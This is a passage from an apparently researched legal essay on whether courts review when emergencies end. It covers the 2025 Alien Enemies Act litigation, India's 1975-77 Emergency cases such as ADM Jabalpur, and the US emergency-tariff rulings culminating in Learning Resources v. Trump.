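The Act that the government used against Ludecke also applies without a declared war if a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the president proclaims it. On March 14, 2025, President Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in Venezuelan prisons, was doing this, partly at the direction of the Venezuelan government. The proclamation made gang members who were Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or older liable to immediate removal, unless they were naturalized or lawful permanent residents.

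The people it affected argued that no invasion had ever existed, not that one had ended. Their cases are still relevant because they test whether the deference in *Ludecke*, which involved a formally declared war, also applies when someone must determine whether a condition, such as an invasion, exists.

Vladeck's *The End of the Alien Enemies* describes what happened next. On March 15 a judge in Washington ordered a halt to the removals, but the government did not turn back planes already in the air. On April 7 the Supreme Court lifted that order by a vote of five to four. It held that detainees had to bring habeas corpus petitions, in which prisoners ask a court to decide whether their detention is legal, and usually had to file them where the government was holding them. It also held that the government had to give detainees enough notice to do so. When the government seemed about to remove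 a group from northern Texas without that notice, the Court blocked the removal shortly before 1 a.m. on April 19.

In September 2025 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided the main question. It blocked removals under the Act "because we find no invasion or predatory incursion" (quoted in Reason's *The 5th Circuit Rejects Trump's Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act*, 2025). The majority relied mainly on its interpretation of the statute. It held that an invasion or predatory incursion requires at least some military action and that the gang's activities included none, so it did not need to second-guess intelligence reports about how dangerous the gang was.

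Four weeks later, the full Fifth Circuit set the ruling aside at the government's request and agreed to rehear the case. Judge Leslie Southwick, who had written the majority opinion, objected that the parties deserved conclusive answers and that only the U.S. Supreme Court could give them. The government then deported all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. On August 13, the full court dismissed the appeal as moot because no ruling could now help the people who had brought it (*W.M.M. v. Trump*, Elrod, 2026). The detainees' lawyers offered five replacements, but the court refused to add them on appeal, though it left the trial judge free to do so.

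Judge James Ho agreed with Elrod that the case was moot but wanted to rule for the president anyway. He argued that courts do not ask whether a war declared by Congress is real, and that the Act lists invasions alongside declared wars, so judges should defer equally to a president's proclamation of an invasion. He added that the Act also covers threatened invasions, which call for prediction. He relied on *Martin* for the secrecy of the evidence and on *Ludecke* for the limits of judges' competence.

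The argument is weakest where it compares an invasion to a war. The Act's condition for war is a declaration by Congress, and a court can confirm that one exists. An invasion, under the Act, must both occur and be proclaimed. If the proclamation were enough to prove the invasion, the requirement that one occur would add nothing.

No binding precedent settles whether the 2025 proclamation was lawful. Vladeck argues that the government deliberately avoided one by asking the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case instead of going to the Supreme Court, and by removing the plaintiffs under other laws. He still counts the litigation as a practical defeat for the government, because there is no public sign that it has removed anyone under the Act since March 15, 2025. On November 9, Laila (2026) reported in *DOJ Drops Appeal of Injunction Blocking Alien Enemies Act Deportations* that the Justice Department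 had also abandoned an appeal in California, although Vladeck had not known of one in August.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about proclaimed invasions in a different case. Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border* reports that the Court has agreed to consider whether a separate proclamation of an invasion lets the government deport people quickly at the border and stop them from seeking asylum.

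### Is the deference justified?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, gave the best-known defence of judicial restraint in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that in an emergency the government has to trade some liberty for security, and that there is no reason to expect judges to make that trade better than officials do. They concluded that courts should defer more during an emergency and return to normal review afterwards. This leaves open who decides that the emergency has ended. If courts defer on that question too, the government chooses when normal review resumes.

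Much of the case for deference rests on expertise, since judges are generalists while defence and intelligence agencies study threats full time. David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher who wrote *The Constitution of Law* (2006), accepts that judges should respect expert decisions, but he thinks officials must earn that respect by giving reasons a court can examine. Glass adds that courts have made workable law out of phrases as vague as "restraint of trade". He asks them only to say when something is clearly not an emergency, not to define one exactly. This answers the expertise argument when an emergency has obviously ended or when the statute sets a measurable condition, but it does not help much when specialists disagree about whether a threat remains.

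The government also has better information, some of it secret, and a judge who sees only some of it may wrongly conclude that a danger has passed. But officials can misuse this advantage. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, relying on a general's report about their loyalty. Glass recounts that the report contained material misstatements and that the government knew it. At the hearing, the justices asked how they could second-guess the general, and the government's lawyer defended the report instead of admitting the doubts about it. Justice Douglas, who voted with the majority, later regretted following the Pentagon so literally. The Venezuelan cases are a recent parallel because, according to Vladeck, the administration's own intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis of the 2025 proclamation.

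The need for speed becomes a weaker reason for courts to defer as an emergency goes on. Story was right that soldiers cannot wait for a trial, but by the time someone claims that the danger has passed, there has usually been time to gather evidence. David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, argued in *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003) that courts often do their most useful work after the panic has faded, when they can look back and set limits for the next crisis. A president who loses a case can also regain the power quickly, because the National Emergencies Act allows a new declaration the same day if the threat returns.

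But waiting has drawbacks too. Glass notes that by the time President Biden ended the border emergency, the Defense Department had spent billions of dollars on the wall and signed contracts that outlasted the emergency.

Posner and Vermeule also argue that voters can punish a president who gives up emergency powers too early or keeps them too long, but cannot remove a federal judge. Cole replied in a 2008 review of their book that governments tend to place the burdens of an emergency on people with little political power, often foreigners. Ludecke, the Guantanamo prisoners and the Venezuelans in Texas could not vote in American elections. Elections also come at fixed times, and a president in a final term will not face re-election.

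Riegelhaupt's *Manufactured Emergencies* describes how the Roman Republic limited emergency power. Two consuls decided whether to appoint a dictator, who served for at most six months, so the dictator, unlike an American president, did not judge whether emergency power was still needed. Writing about the pandemic in 2020, Somin argued that ordinary judicial review makes it harder to use an emergency as a pretext.

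The last argument is that courts could lose authority by ruling that an emergency is over. Judges can't enforce their own rulings, and a president who believes the danger is real may ignore them. In 1942, while the Supreme Court was considering the military trial of German saboteurs, President Roosevelt let it be known that he would have them shot if the tribunal found them guilty, whatever the Court decided. The Court upheld the trial. The planes that did not turn back in March 2025 show that the risk remains, although the government appears to have obeyed the Supreme Court's later orders. Glass also worries that judges appointed by different parties would assess emergencies differently, and that the public would stop seeing them as impartial.

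Dyzenhaus warns that a court creates a "grey hole" when it claims to review emergency measures but approves whatever the government does. The measures then only appear to be under legal control. He considers this worse than an open absence of law because the court's approval makes the government's actions look legitimate. On that view, a judge who cannot examine the evidence properly does less harm by declining to decide whether the emergency continues than by ruling, after a token inquiry, that it does.

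To limit the risk of confrontation, Glass would reserve strict review for what he calls partisan emergencies, which are domestic emergencies whose existence the parties dispute. He identifies the repeated extension of an emergency that is over as a separate problem, but does not propose the same strict review for it. He would also exclude emergencies about foreign affairs, which make up most of those now in force. So even supporters of judicial review offer limited help to a challenger who says that a real foreign threat has faded.

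Both sides of this debate draw on famous cases, which may not be typical. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), by Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal, looks for a general pattern in the civil rights and liberties cases that the Court decided over six decades, beginning in the 1940s. It records whether the person claiming a right won each case. Comparing raw win rates in war and peace would mislead, because different kinds of cases reach the Court at different times. The study therefore uses statistical matching to pair wartime cases with peacetime cases that are similar in other respects, such as the subject and the justices' political leanings.

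"The Supreme Court During Crisis" found that during wars and other international crises, the justices were substantially less likely to side with people claiming violations of their rights. It found this effect only in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals, and no evidence of a change in cases about the war itself. War cases are a small part of the Court's work, so an effect there would be harder to detect. The data also do not separate out claims that a war had ended.

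They suggested that when a case concerns the war directly, the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress and the president have both approved the measure. This explanation fits the decisions in this section fairly well. McKenna in 1923 and Frankfurter in 1948 each pointed to what the political branches had done, and neither tried to measure the remaining danger. A challenger before such a court would do better to show that Congress had withdrawn its approval than to prove that the threat was gone.

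## What did India's courts do about the Emergency of 1975 to 1977?

When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government proclaimed an emergency in June 1975, an earlier one, proclaimed in 1971 over a two-week war with Pakistan, was still in force. In 1974, the Supreme Court had refused to decide whether the 1971 emergency was over.

### The emergency left over from a war

Article 352 of the Constitution let the president, acting on the government's advice, proclaim an emergency if "satisfied" that war, external aggression or internal disturbance threatened India's security. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the proclamation within two months. Once approved, it needed no renewal and lasted until the government revoked it.

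Indian governments were slow to revoke emergencies. The country's first emergency began in October 1962 over a border war with China and continued until January 1968, although the war ended in about a month. In *Resolution re lifting of emergency* (1966), a debate in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, one member complained that the state of Bihar had used emergency powers during food protests to arrest a trade union's officials and confiscate their jeep.

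The 1971 emergency also outlasted the war that prompted it. Parliament approved it on December 4, the day after Pakistan attacked, and Pakistan's army in the east surrendered on December 16. The government kept the proclamation in force, and in November 1974 the president relied on it to stop people detained as smugglers from going to court to enforce their rights.

A day labourer in West Bengal brought the case that tested whether this emergency had ended. According to *Bhut Nath Mete vs The State Of West Bengal* (Krishnaiyer, 1974), officials accused Mete of breaking into railway wagons three times and looting wheat and tea. Mete said that a magistrate had discharged him in the criminal cases. Officials then held him under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act of 1971 (MISA), which allowed detention without trial to protect security, public order or essential supplies. The state ordered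 his detention for twelve months or until the Defence of India Act expired, whichever was later. That Act was to expire six months after the emergency ended, so the government could keep Mete in prison longer by prolonging the emergency.

His lawyer argued that no real emergency remained. Justice V.R. Krishnaiyer (often spelled Krishna Iyer) rejected this "summarily", but gave several reasons. The validity of a proclamation depended on the president's own satisfaction that a grave emergency existed. Courts were poorly equipped to judge such matters, which the Constitution had assigned to other branches. English judges had said in 1920 that only the executive could determine whether a military emergency continued. Krishnaiyer accepted that prolonging an emergency without cause could "devalue democracy", but he thought the appeal should be "to the polls and not to the courts".

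He also wrote that the petitioner carried a heavy burden of proving "the effective end of emergency" and had not met it. This reason fits badly with the others, because if no court may decide the question, the petitioner's evidence does not matter. A later challenger could have read the passage as leaving room for a stronger case, but Krishnaiyer did not say what would have been enough.

Mete still went free. The police had sent the officials who approved his detention a dossier that described him as poor, uneducated and a friend of notorious wagon breakers, but nobody had shown it to him. The Court held that this denied him the fair chance to answer that the Constitution guaranteed to detainees. So in 1974 a prisoner could still make the government obey the rules on detention, even though he could not challenge the emergency itself.

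### How the government closed the courts

On June 12, 1975, the Allahabad High Court found that Gandhi had used government officials to help her 1971 election campaign. It cancelled her election and barred her from office for six years. She asked the Supreme Court to suspend the ruling until it heard her appeal. Justice Krishnaiyer, sitting alone during the summer recess, heard the request (Bhatt, 2025, *Fifty Years Of The Emergency*). On June 24 he allowed her to remain prime minister but refused the unconditional stay she wanted.

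The next day she advised the president to proclaim an emergency on the ground of internal disturbance, without consulting her Cabinet. Police arrested hundreds of opposition politicians overnight, and the government imposed censorship. An official inquiry led by a former chief justice, J.C. Shah, concluded in 1978 that she had acted to protect herself from the Allahabad ruling. *Why Emergency*, the government's paper defending the proclamation, cited problems as far back as the unstable state governments that followed the 1967 elections. Unstable coalitions are a chronic problem in politics, so a court would have had trouble deciding when that danger had ended.

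The government then took four legal steps. On June 27 the president suspended the right to go to court to enforce Articles 14 (equality), 21 (life and liberty) and 22 (treatment of detainees) of the Constitution. The order was to last as long as the proclamations of 1971 and 1975 were in force. Two days later an amendment to MISA let officials withhold the reasons for a detention from the detainee and made those reasons a state secret. The 38th Amendment to the Constitution followed in August. In January 1976 the president extended the June order to Article 19, which protects speech, assembly and other freedoms.

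The 38th Amendment addressed the question raised in Mete by making the president's satisfaction "final and conclusive" and barring courts from considering the validity of a proclamation or of its "continued operation". Law Minister H.R. Gokhale presented it as a clarification. In the Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Thirty-ninth Amendment) Bill, 1975* (1975), which uses the measure's earlier number, he quoted Krishnaiyer's ruling as proof that the law was already clear, but complained that litigants kept raising the issue. A government supporter called the bill insurance against "the ingenuity of lawyers and fallibility of Judges".

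There was little opposition, since many opposition leaders were in prison. In the lower house, the Lok Sabha (1975), members who were still free asked whether there was any point in staying, because the censor had banned newspapers from reporting their speeches.

Another clause of the same amendment barred claims brought after the emergency. The Supreme Court had held in 1963 that an order suspending access to the courts left the underlying rights intact, so people could sue over violations once the emergency ended. The government added the clause to prevent such suits, as the Allahabad High Court (2018) explains in a history of the litigation.

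### ADM Jabalpur

Detainees across India applied to the High Courts, the senior courts of the states, for habeas corpus. The government argued that the order of June 27 barred the applications. Nine High Courts disagreed and held that they could still check whether a detention met the main conditions of MISA and whether officials had acted in good faith.

The Supreme Court of India's *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur Vs. Shivakant Shukla* (1976) records that even the High Courts that ruled for the detainees thought they could not decide whether the proclamation of emergency was justified or whether the government was continuing it in bad faith.

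The government appealed, and on April 28, 1976, the Supreme Court reversed the High Courts by four votes to one. Article 21 allows the state to take a person's life or liberty only by a procedure set out in law. Chief Justice A.N. Ray held that it was the only source of a right to liberty against the state. Any habeas corpus application was therefore an attempt to enforce Article 21, and the president had suspended the right to do that. Ray concluded that no detainee could apply, even if the detention violated MISA or the official had acted out of malice. He also upheld the rule that kept the reasons for a detention secret.

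The Supreme Court of India's decision in *Makhan Singh vs State of Punjab* (1963), from the emergency over China, was the obvious obstacle to the majority's ruling, because it had let detainees argue that officials had broken the detention law. The majority distinguished the case by the wording of the two emergency orders. The order of 1962 had applied only to people held under the Defence of India Act, so it did not cover anyone whom officials held in breach of that Act. The order of 1975 had no such limit.

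Counsel for the detainees asked what would stop officials from killing prisoners, and cited governments that had done so. Ray replied that there was no record of such killings in India, England or America during an emergency, and that nobody could reasonably assume they would happen. Justice M.H. Beg was satisfied that someone wrongly detained could complain to more senior officials. Justices Y.V. Chandrachud and P.N. Bhagwati were the other two judges in the majority. Bhagwati admitted that the secrecy rule had caused him "great anxiety", but voted to uphold it.

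Justice H.R. Khanna dissented. He argued that the state had no power to imprison anyone without legal authority, and that this had been Indian law before the Constitution. Article 21 confirmed the principle but did not create it, so suspending Article 21 could not remove it. The president's order covered only fundamental rights, whereas a detainee who said officials had ignored the conditions in MISA was relying on an ordinary statute that Parliament had not suspended. Khanna added that nothing in the Constitution allowed anyone to suspend the High Courts' power to issue habeas corpus.

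Khanna's reading is more logical. MISA limited when officials could detain people, but on the majority's view officials could ignore those limits and no court could stop them. The government had never asked Parliament for that power. Khanna ended his opinion by calling a dissent an appeal to "the brooding spirit of the law", a phrase he borrowed from Charles Evans Hughes, the American chief justice who wrote *Blaisdell*. In January 1977 the government passed Khanna over for chief justice in favour of Beg, and Khanna resigned.

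*ADM Jabalpur* decided whether a detainee could apply for habeas corpus while the president's orders were in force and, if so, what a court could examine. It is often cited, too broadly, as the case in which India's judges approved the Emergency. Ray noted that nobody had argued about the 38th Amendment. The amendment still mattered, because the orders lasted only as long as the proclamations, and a ruling that the emergency was over would have let detainees apply to the courts again. Together, the judgment and the amendment meant that a prisoner could not contest the detention until the emergency ended, and could not ask a court to find that it had ended.

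Two detainees challenged the emergency in the Delhi High Court in the summer of 1976, and the court dismissed both petitions (Narain, 1976, *Pran Nath Lekhi vs Union Of India And Ors*). Lekhi, who argued his own case, had first asked the court to declare that continuing the 1971 emergency was also illegal, but at the hearing he challenged only the 1975 proclamation. He argued that the 38th Amendment protected the proclamation itself from judicial review and not the president's satisfaction that an emergency existed, but the court held that it protected both.

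The other petitioner, A.C. Shubh, argued that the amendment was itself invalid. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Supreme Court had held that Parliament may not amend away the basic structure of the Constitution. Narain did not find judicial review in the lists of basic features that the judges had drawn up in that case, and concluded that Parliament could exclude it. But he also quoted a passage in which Khanna called judicial review "an integral part of our constitutional system". In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a different amendment partly because it shut out the courts, which makes Narain's reasoning hard to defend today.

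The Supreme Court extended *ADM Jabalpur* in January 1977. In *Union of India etc. Vs. Bhanudas Krishna Gawde and Ors. etc* (1977), people detained as smugglers sought better conditions rather than release. High Courts had allowed some of them to buy food from outside, see their own doctors or have more visits. The justices set aside the High Courts' orders, describing the president's orders as a "blanket ban" on judicial inquiry into any deprivation of liberty, including prison conditions.

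### An election ends it

By then Gandhi had called an election. Krishnaiyer had told Mete to seek his remedy in elections, but the Constitution allowed Parliament to extend its own term during an emergency, a year at a time. An election was due by early 1976, but the Lok Sabha elected in 1971 had postponed it in February 1976 and again that November. The government that held the emergency powers therefore also controlled the remedy that Krishnaiyer preferred.

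No court or law forced Indira Gandhi to call an election in January 1977. The judgment in *State of Rajasthan v. Union of India* notes that the Lok Sabha could have continued for another year. Historians still disagree about why she called it. In March, her party lost a national election for the first time since independence.

The two emergencies ended separately, on dates given in *Baburao Alias P.B. Samant vs Union Of India (Uoi) And Ors* (Venkataramiah, 1987). The acting president revoked the 1975 proclamation on March 21, as the election results came in, and the 1971 proclamation on March 27, three days after the new government took office. The 1971 emergency, over the war with Pakistan, had lasted more than five years after the fighting ended.

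### What Parliament changed

The new government's main response was the 44th Amendment, which Parliament passed in 1978. *Supreme but not Infallible* (2004), a book of essays on the Supreme Court, notes that it removed "internal disturbance" as a ground for a national emergency. The other changes went further:

| | 1975 to 1977 | Since the 44th Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | War, external aggression or internal disturbance | War, external aggression or armed rebellion |
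| Advice to the president | The prime minister's word was enough in practice | A written decision of the Cabinet |
| Approval by Parliament | Simple majorities within two months | Within one month, by a majority of all members of each House and two-thirds of those voting |
| Duration | Until the government revoked it | Six months, renewable by the same majorities |
| Ending it early | The government decided | The Lok Sabha can force revocation by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can demand a sitting to vote on it |
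| Right to life and liberty | The president could suspend access to the courts | The president cannot |
| Review by courts | Barred from August 1975 | Bar removed |

These rules reverse the position under the US National Emergencies Act, where opponents of an emergency may need two-thirds of both Houses to end it. In India the government needs two-thirds of those voting, twice a year, to keep an emergency going. A court asked to end an Indian emergency today would therefore be reviewing a recent decision by elected representatives, which gives it more reason to defer. India has apparently not proclaimed a national emergency since, so how well the rules would work in practice is unknown.

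### What later judges said

After the bar was removed, courts still had to decide whether to use their freedom. In the Supreme Court of India's *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (1980), a textile company challenged amendments that Parliament had passed during the Emergency. Bhagwati, writing separately, said that a court could review whether the president had acted in bad faith or beyond his powers, but not whether the facts were serious enough to justify an emergency. This clearly departed from the position he had joined in 1976.

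*Waman Rao* (1981) came closer to the question of when an emergency ends. Landowners argued that the government should have revoked the 1971 proclamation long before February 1976. If so, they said, the Lok Sabha had no right to extend its own term, and everything it passed afterwards was void, including two constitutional amendments. Chandrachud, by then chief justice, wrote that the Court was not disposed to decide whether courts could review a proclamation, and that the evidence was insufficient even if they could. The judges also found themselves "ill-equipped" to decide whether the emergency should have continued after the fighting with Pakistan stopped.

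P.B. Samant, a taxpayer who argued his own case, tried again in 1987. He objected to paying income tax at rates that the extended Lok Sabha had set. Venkataramiah replied that Samant had brought no new evidence and that *Waman Rao* had upheld both proclamations, although Chandrachud had in fact avoided ruling on them directly. These cases show how disruptive a late ruling can be. If the Court had found that the emergency ended in, say, 1972, it would have had to unsettle about ten months of legislation, from constitutional amendments to income tax rates.

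Judges became bolder about reviewing a different kind of emergency. Article 356 lets the president issue a proclamation dismissing a state government that can no longer function under the Constitution, and the central government had used it dozens of times, often against its rivals. The Supreme Court of India's *S.R. Bommai v. U.O.I*, decided by nine judges in 1994, held that courts may review such a proclamation even after Parliament has approved it. They cannot review the president's conclusion itself, but they can examine whether the material behind it was relevant and whether the president acted in good faith. The test is lenient because some relevant material is enough.

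*Bommai* is the most useful Indian precedent for anyone who wants a court to examine an emergency, because it requires the government to produce evidence a judge can read. But it concerned the start of an emergency in a state. A claim that a national emergency has ended would need current evidence, which the government may never have assembled.

The Supreme Court overruled *ADM Jabalpur* in *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 privacy case. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud called the 1976 majority's opinions seriously flawed and held, as Khanna had, that the right to life and liberty does not depend on the Constitution for its existence. *Puttaswamy* did not overrule *Bhut Nath Mete*, so the Court has never withdrawn its statement that the end of an emergency is a matter for voters.

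In 2020 Veera Sarin, a 94-year-old widow, asked the Court to declare the 1975 proclamation unconstitutional. She said the authorities had seized her family's property and driven her and her husband out of the country. That December three judges agreed to consider whether it was feasible or desirable to rule on the proclamation after 45 years, and asked the government to respond. The Court does not appear to have reached a decision.

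### Did the judges fail, or were they powerless?

Many Indian lawyers regard *ADM Jabalpur* as the Supreme Court's worst failure, and they have good evidence. Nine High Courts and Khanna had read the same order and concluded that courts could still review detentions, so the text did not force the Court to rule as it did. Bhagwati said decades later that he had been wrong. The prison-conditions case is even harder to excuse, because letting a detainee see a doctor of his choice would hardly have endangered the state.

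The record contains little open defiance of the courts, although others doubt that a braver judgment would have changed anything. They argue that a government that had jailed its opponents and censored the press would not have freed its prisoners because five judges told it to. In November 1975, a judge in Bombay set aside the censor's ban on eleven items intended for a small monthly, *Freedom First*, and the censor appealed (Madon, 1976, *Binod Rao vs Minocher Rustom Masani*). The wife of the journalist Kuldip Nayar petitioned for his release, stating that he had never joined a party or a demonstration (petition on Indian Kanoon). The government freed him shortly before the Delhi High Court ruled.

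Instead, the government changed the law or the judges. After the Allahabad ruling, it had Parliament remove disputes about a prime minister's election from the courts, and the president signed that amendment the day before the Supreme Court was due to hear Indira Gandhi's appeal. After the Nayar case, it transferred one of the two judges and demoted the other. If Khanna's view had prevailed in April 1976, the government would most likely have responded with another amendment. That might have cancelled the ruling within weeks, but some prisoners could have got out first, and the government would have had to openly claim a power to detain people in breach of its own statute.

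The argument that the courts were powerless does not apply to 1974. When Mete's case reached the Supreme Court, the war had been over for two years, the 38th Amendment did not exist, the press was free and no government had yet punished a judge for releasing detainees. A different ruling could not have prevented the Emergency, because Gandhi could still have proclaimed a new one on other grounds, as she did, but it would have denied Gokhale the precedent he read out to Parliament.

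## What did the US tariff cases decide about the emergency itself?

Three US courts in turn ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in 2025 and 2026, but none decided whether there was an emergency. They ruled on what a president may do during one, so the tariffs ended while the declarations stayed in force. A later case about the replacement tariffs came closer to examining the facts, because the statute used for those tariffs set an economic condition that the judges had to interpret.

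### What the emergency statute requires

Trump based the tariffs on the main US sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Its predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, gave the president control over dealings with wartime enemies, and Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies in 1933. The U.S. Court of International Trade recounted in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) that Congress confined the older Act to wartime in 1977 and wrote IEEPA for other emergencies, intending the new powers to be narrower.

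Before using IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transaction in foreign-owned property, including imports and exports, but only to "deal with" that threat.

A challenger can argue that the threat is not unusual or does not exist, that the measure does not deal with the threat, or that the statute does not authorize the measure. Only the argument about the threat would require a judge to examine the emergency itself.

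### Nixon's surcharge

IEEPA does not mention tariffs. The government's best precedent came from August 1971, when President Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments and put a 10 percent surcharge on dutiable imports. The surcharge lasted less than five months, and exceptions brought the effective rate down to 4.8 percent. Nixon had relied on two trade statutes, and government lawyers turned to the Trading with the Enemy Act only after importers sued.

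A customs court ruled against the surcharge in 1974, but an appeals court reversed that decision the following year in *Yoshida*. It held that the power to "regulate" importation in an emergency included a surcharge reasonably related to the emergency. But it approved this surcharge because it was temporary and stayed within rates Congress had authorized. The judges warned that declaring an emergency was "not a talisman" that let a president rewrite the tariff schedules.

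The *Yoshida* judges declined to review the emergency itself, which they considered an essentially political question, but they did examine how the surcharge related to it. When Congress passed IEEPA two years later, it reused the wording about regulating importation that the judges had interpreted.

### Two emergencies and their tariffs

On January 20, 2025, Trump declared emergencies over the southern border and over drug cartels. On February 1 he widened the border emergency to cover what he called Canada's and China's failure to stop drug traffickers and their suppliers. He imposed duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China, which he later raised to 20 percent. He used the tariffs to pressure these governments. On February 3 he postponed the Canadian and Mexican duties for a month because both governments had taken "immediate steps"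 against migration and drugs.

On April 2 Trump declared another emergency, over "large and persistent" deficits in goods trade. He put a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates of up to 50 percent for 57 countries. The rate for China rose from 34 to 125 percent in about a week. Including the drug tariffs, the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

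An obvious objection to the trade emergency was that the statute requires an unusual threat, but the United States had run a trade deficit every year since the mid-1970s, and the president's own order called the deficits persistent. The government could reply that a slow decline can eventually become dangerous. The order claimed that the deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing and made supply chains vulnerable. A court that took up this dispute would have had to decide when a chronic problem becomes an emergency and what would count as its end.

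### The trade court asks whether the tariffs fit the threat

Five small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court in New York. The case is named after one of the businesses, the wine importer V.O.S. Selections. Another, Terry Precision Cycling, expected the tariffs to cost it about $250,000 by the end of 2025. On May 28, three judges unanimously struck down both sets of tariffs, each for a different reason.

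The U.S. Court of International Trade struck down the worldwide tariffs because they had no limits. It reasoned that Congress could not constitutionally give the president unlimited power to tax imports, so the power to "regulate" importation had to be narrower. *Yoshida* did not help the government, because Nixon's surcharge had limits that Trump's tariffs lacked. The court later confirmed that it had not decided whether IEEPA allowed any tariffs at all. The importers had also argued that a decades-old trade deficit was neither unusual nor extraordinary, but the court did not need to rule on that.

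On the drug tariffs, the trade court came closer to reviewing the emergency itself. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government argued that the political question doctrine prevented judges from reviewing the president's assessment of the threat. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright and Political Questions* (2025) quotes the court's answer, that it could "manage" the standards in the phrase "deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat". The judges relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The judge in the 2020 border wall case had thought the word "emergency" too vague to apply, but the trade court had a longer phrase to interpret and treated it as ordinary statutory language.

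The judges then held that a measure "deals with" a threat only if the two are directly linked. A duty on lawful goods burdens the country they come from, in the hope that its government will do more to stop smugglers, but the duty itself does not stop them. If such pressure were enough, almost any burden on a foreign country would qualify. The judges did not question that drug trafficking was a real threat, and they took no view on whether the pressure would work.

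Commentators described the ruling more broadly. Dechert's *Federal Trade Court Strikes Down President Trump's Tariffs* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the political question doctrine did not bar review of whether the president had properly invoked the emergency law. That fairly describes the power the court claimed, but the court used only part of that power.

The same reasoning could help someone who argues that an emergency has ended. If IEEPA powers exist only to deal with a threat, a measure that continues after the threat has ended no longer has a lawful purpose. The challenger would still have to persuade a judge that the threat had ended, which nobody in the tariff cases had to prove.

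A writer in Just Security, an online law journal, criticized the decision, pointing out that IEEPA is very broadly worded and that an appeals court had upheld Nixon's tariffs under identical language. The higher courts never ruled on the "deal with" argument, because they found a simpler reason to reject the drug tariffs.

### The appeals court and the Supreme Court

The government kept collecting the tariffs while it appealed. On August 29, 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the core of the trade court's ruling 7–4 in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025). The majority held that the power to regulate importation did not cover such open-ended tariffs. This reasoning applied to both sets of tariffs, so the court did not need to compare the drug tariffs with the drug threat. Four of the seven judges in the majority would also have held that IEEPA allows no tariffs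 at all, while the four dissenters thought it allowed the challenged tariffs.

The Supreme Court took the broader view on February 20, 2026, holding by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the Court's opinion. The company Learning Resources had sued in the wrong court, so the justices ordered its case dismissed and settled the question in the V.O.S. case, which they had joined to it.

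Roberts's reasons were about language and history, and none required evidence about fentanyl or trade. IEEPA lists nine kinds of action the president may take, and the list doesn't mention duties. The government could not name another statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its first half century. *Yoshida* was a single, "expressly limited" opinion from a specialist appeals court, so it could not have settled what the words meant before Congress reused them.

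Roberts discussed emergencies in a part of the opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. This plurality relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to delegate a power of great economic or political importance. Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading, a president could gain unlimited tariff power by issuing an emergency declaration "which the Government asserts is unreviewable". He added that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could then stop the president.

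The government wanted the Court to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, but Roberts refused. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", which Jackson wrote in the 1952 case that stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Roberts added that dozens of IEEPA emergencies "remain ongoing today", including the first, over the hostages in Iran.

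The plurality treated the government's claim that nobody can review a declaration as a reason to read the statute narrowly, without deciding whether the claim was right. It reasoned that Congress is less likely to have meant a declaration to release so much power if no court will check whether an emergency exists or has ended. A government that persuades judges not to review the emergency may therefore find that they read its emergency powers more strictly. But only three justices adopted this reasoning, while Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The argument also helps a challenger only where the statute is unclear. If Congress had included "tariffs" in the statute's list of powers, the government would probably have won without anyone examining the emergency.

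Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. He also suggested that the president could impose most of the same tariffs under other statutes. Roberts replied that those statutes contain procedures and limits that IEEPA lacks. He ended by disclaiming any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs", which would have been hard to reconcile with a ruling on whether trade deficits endangered the country.

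### The declarations outlive the tariffs

Trump ended the IEEPA duties on the day of the decision. His order, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (Federal Register, 2026), gave "recent events" as its only reason. It withdrew duties under nine earlier orders, which concerned drugs, trade deficits, Venezuelan oil, Brazil, Russia, Cuba and Iran. But it stated that all the underlying emergencies "remain in effect".

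Trump had renewed the border and cartel emergencies in January, in the Federal Register's *Notice of January 12, 2026* (2026). The trade emergency was due to expire in April, and on March 24, a month after losing in the Supreme Court, he renewed it for another year. The Federal Register's *Notice of March 24, 2026* (2026) states that the circumstances "continue to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat". It contains no trade figures and does not mention that the emergency tariffs had ended, though the National Emergencies Act did not require it to include either.

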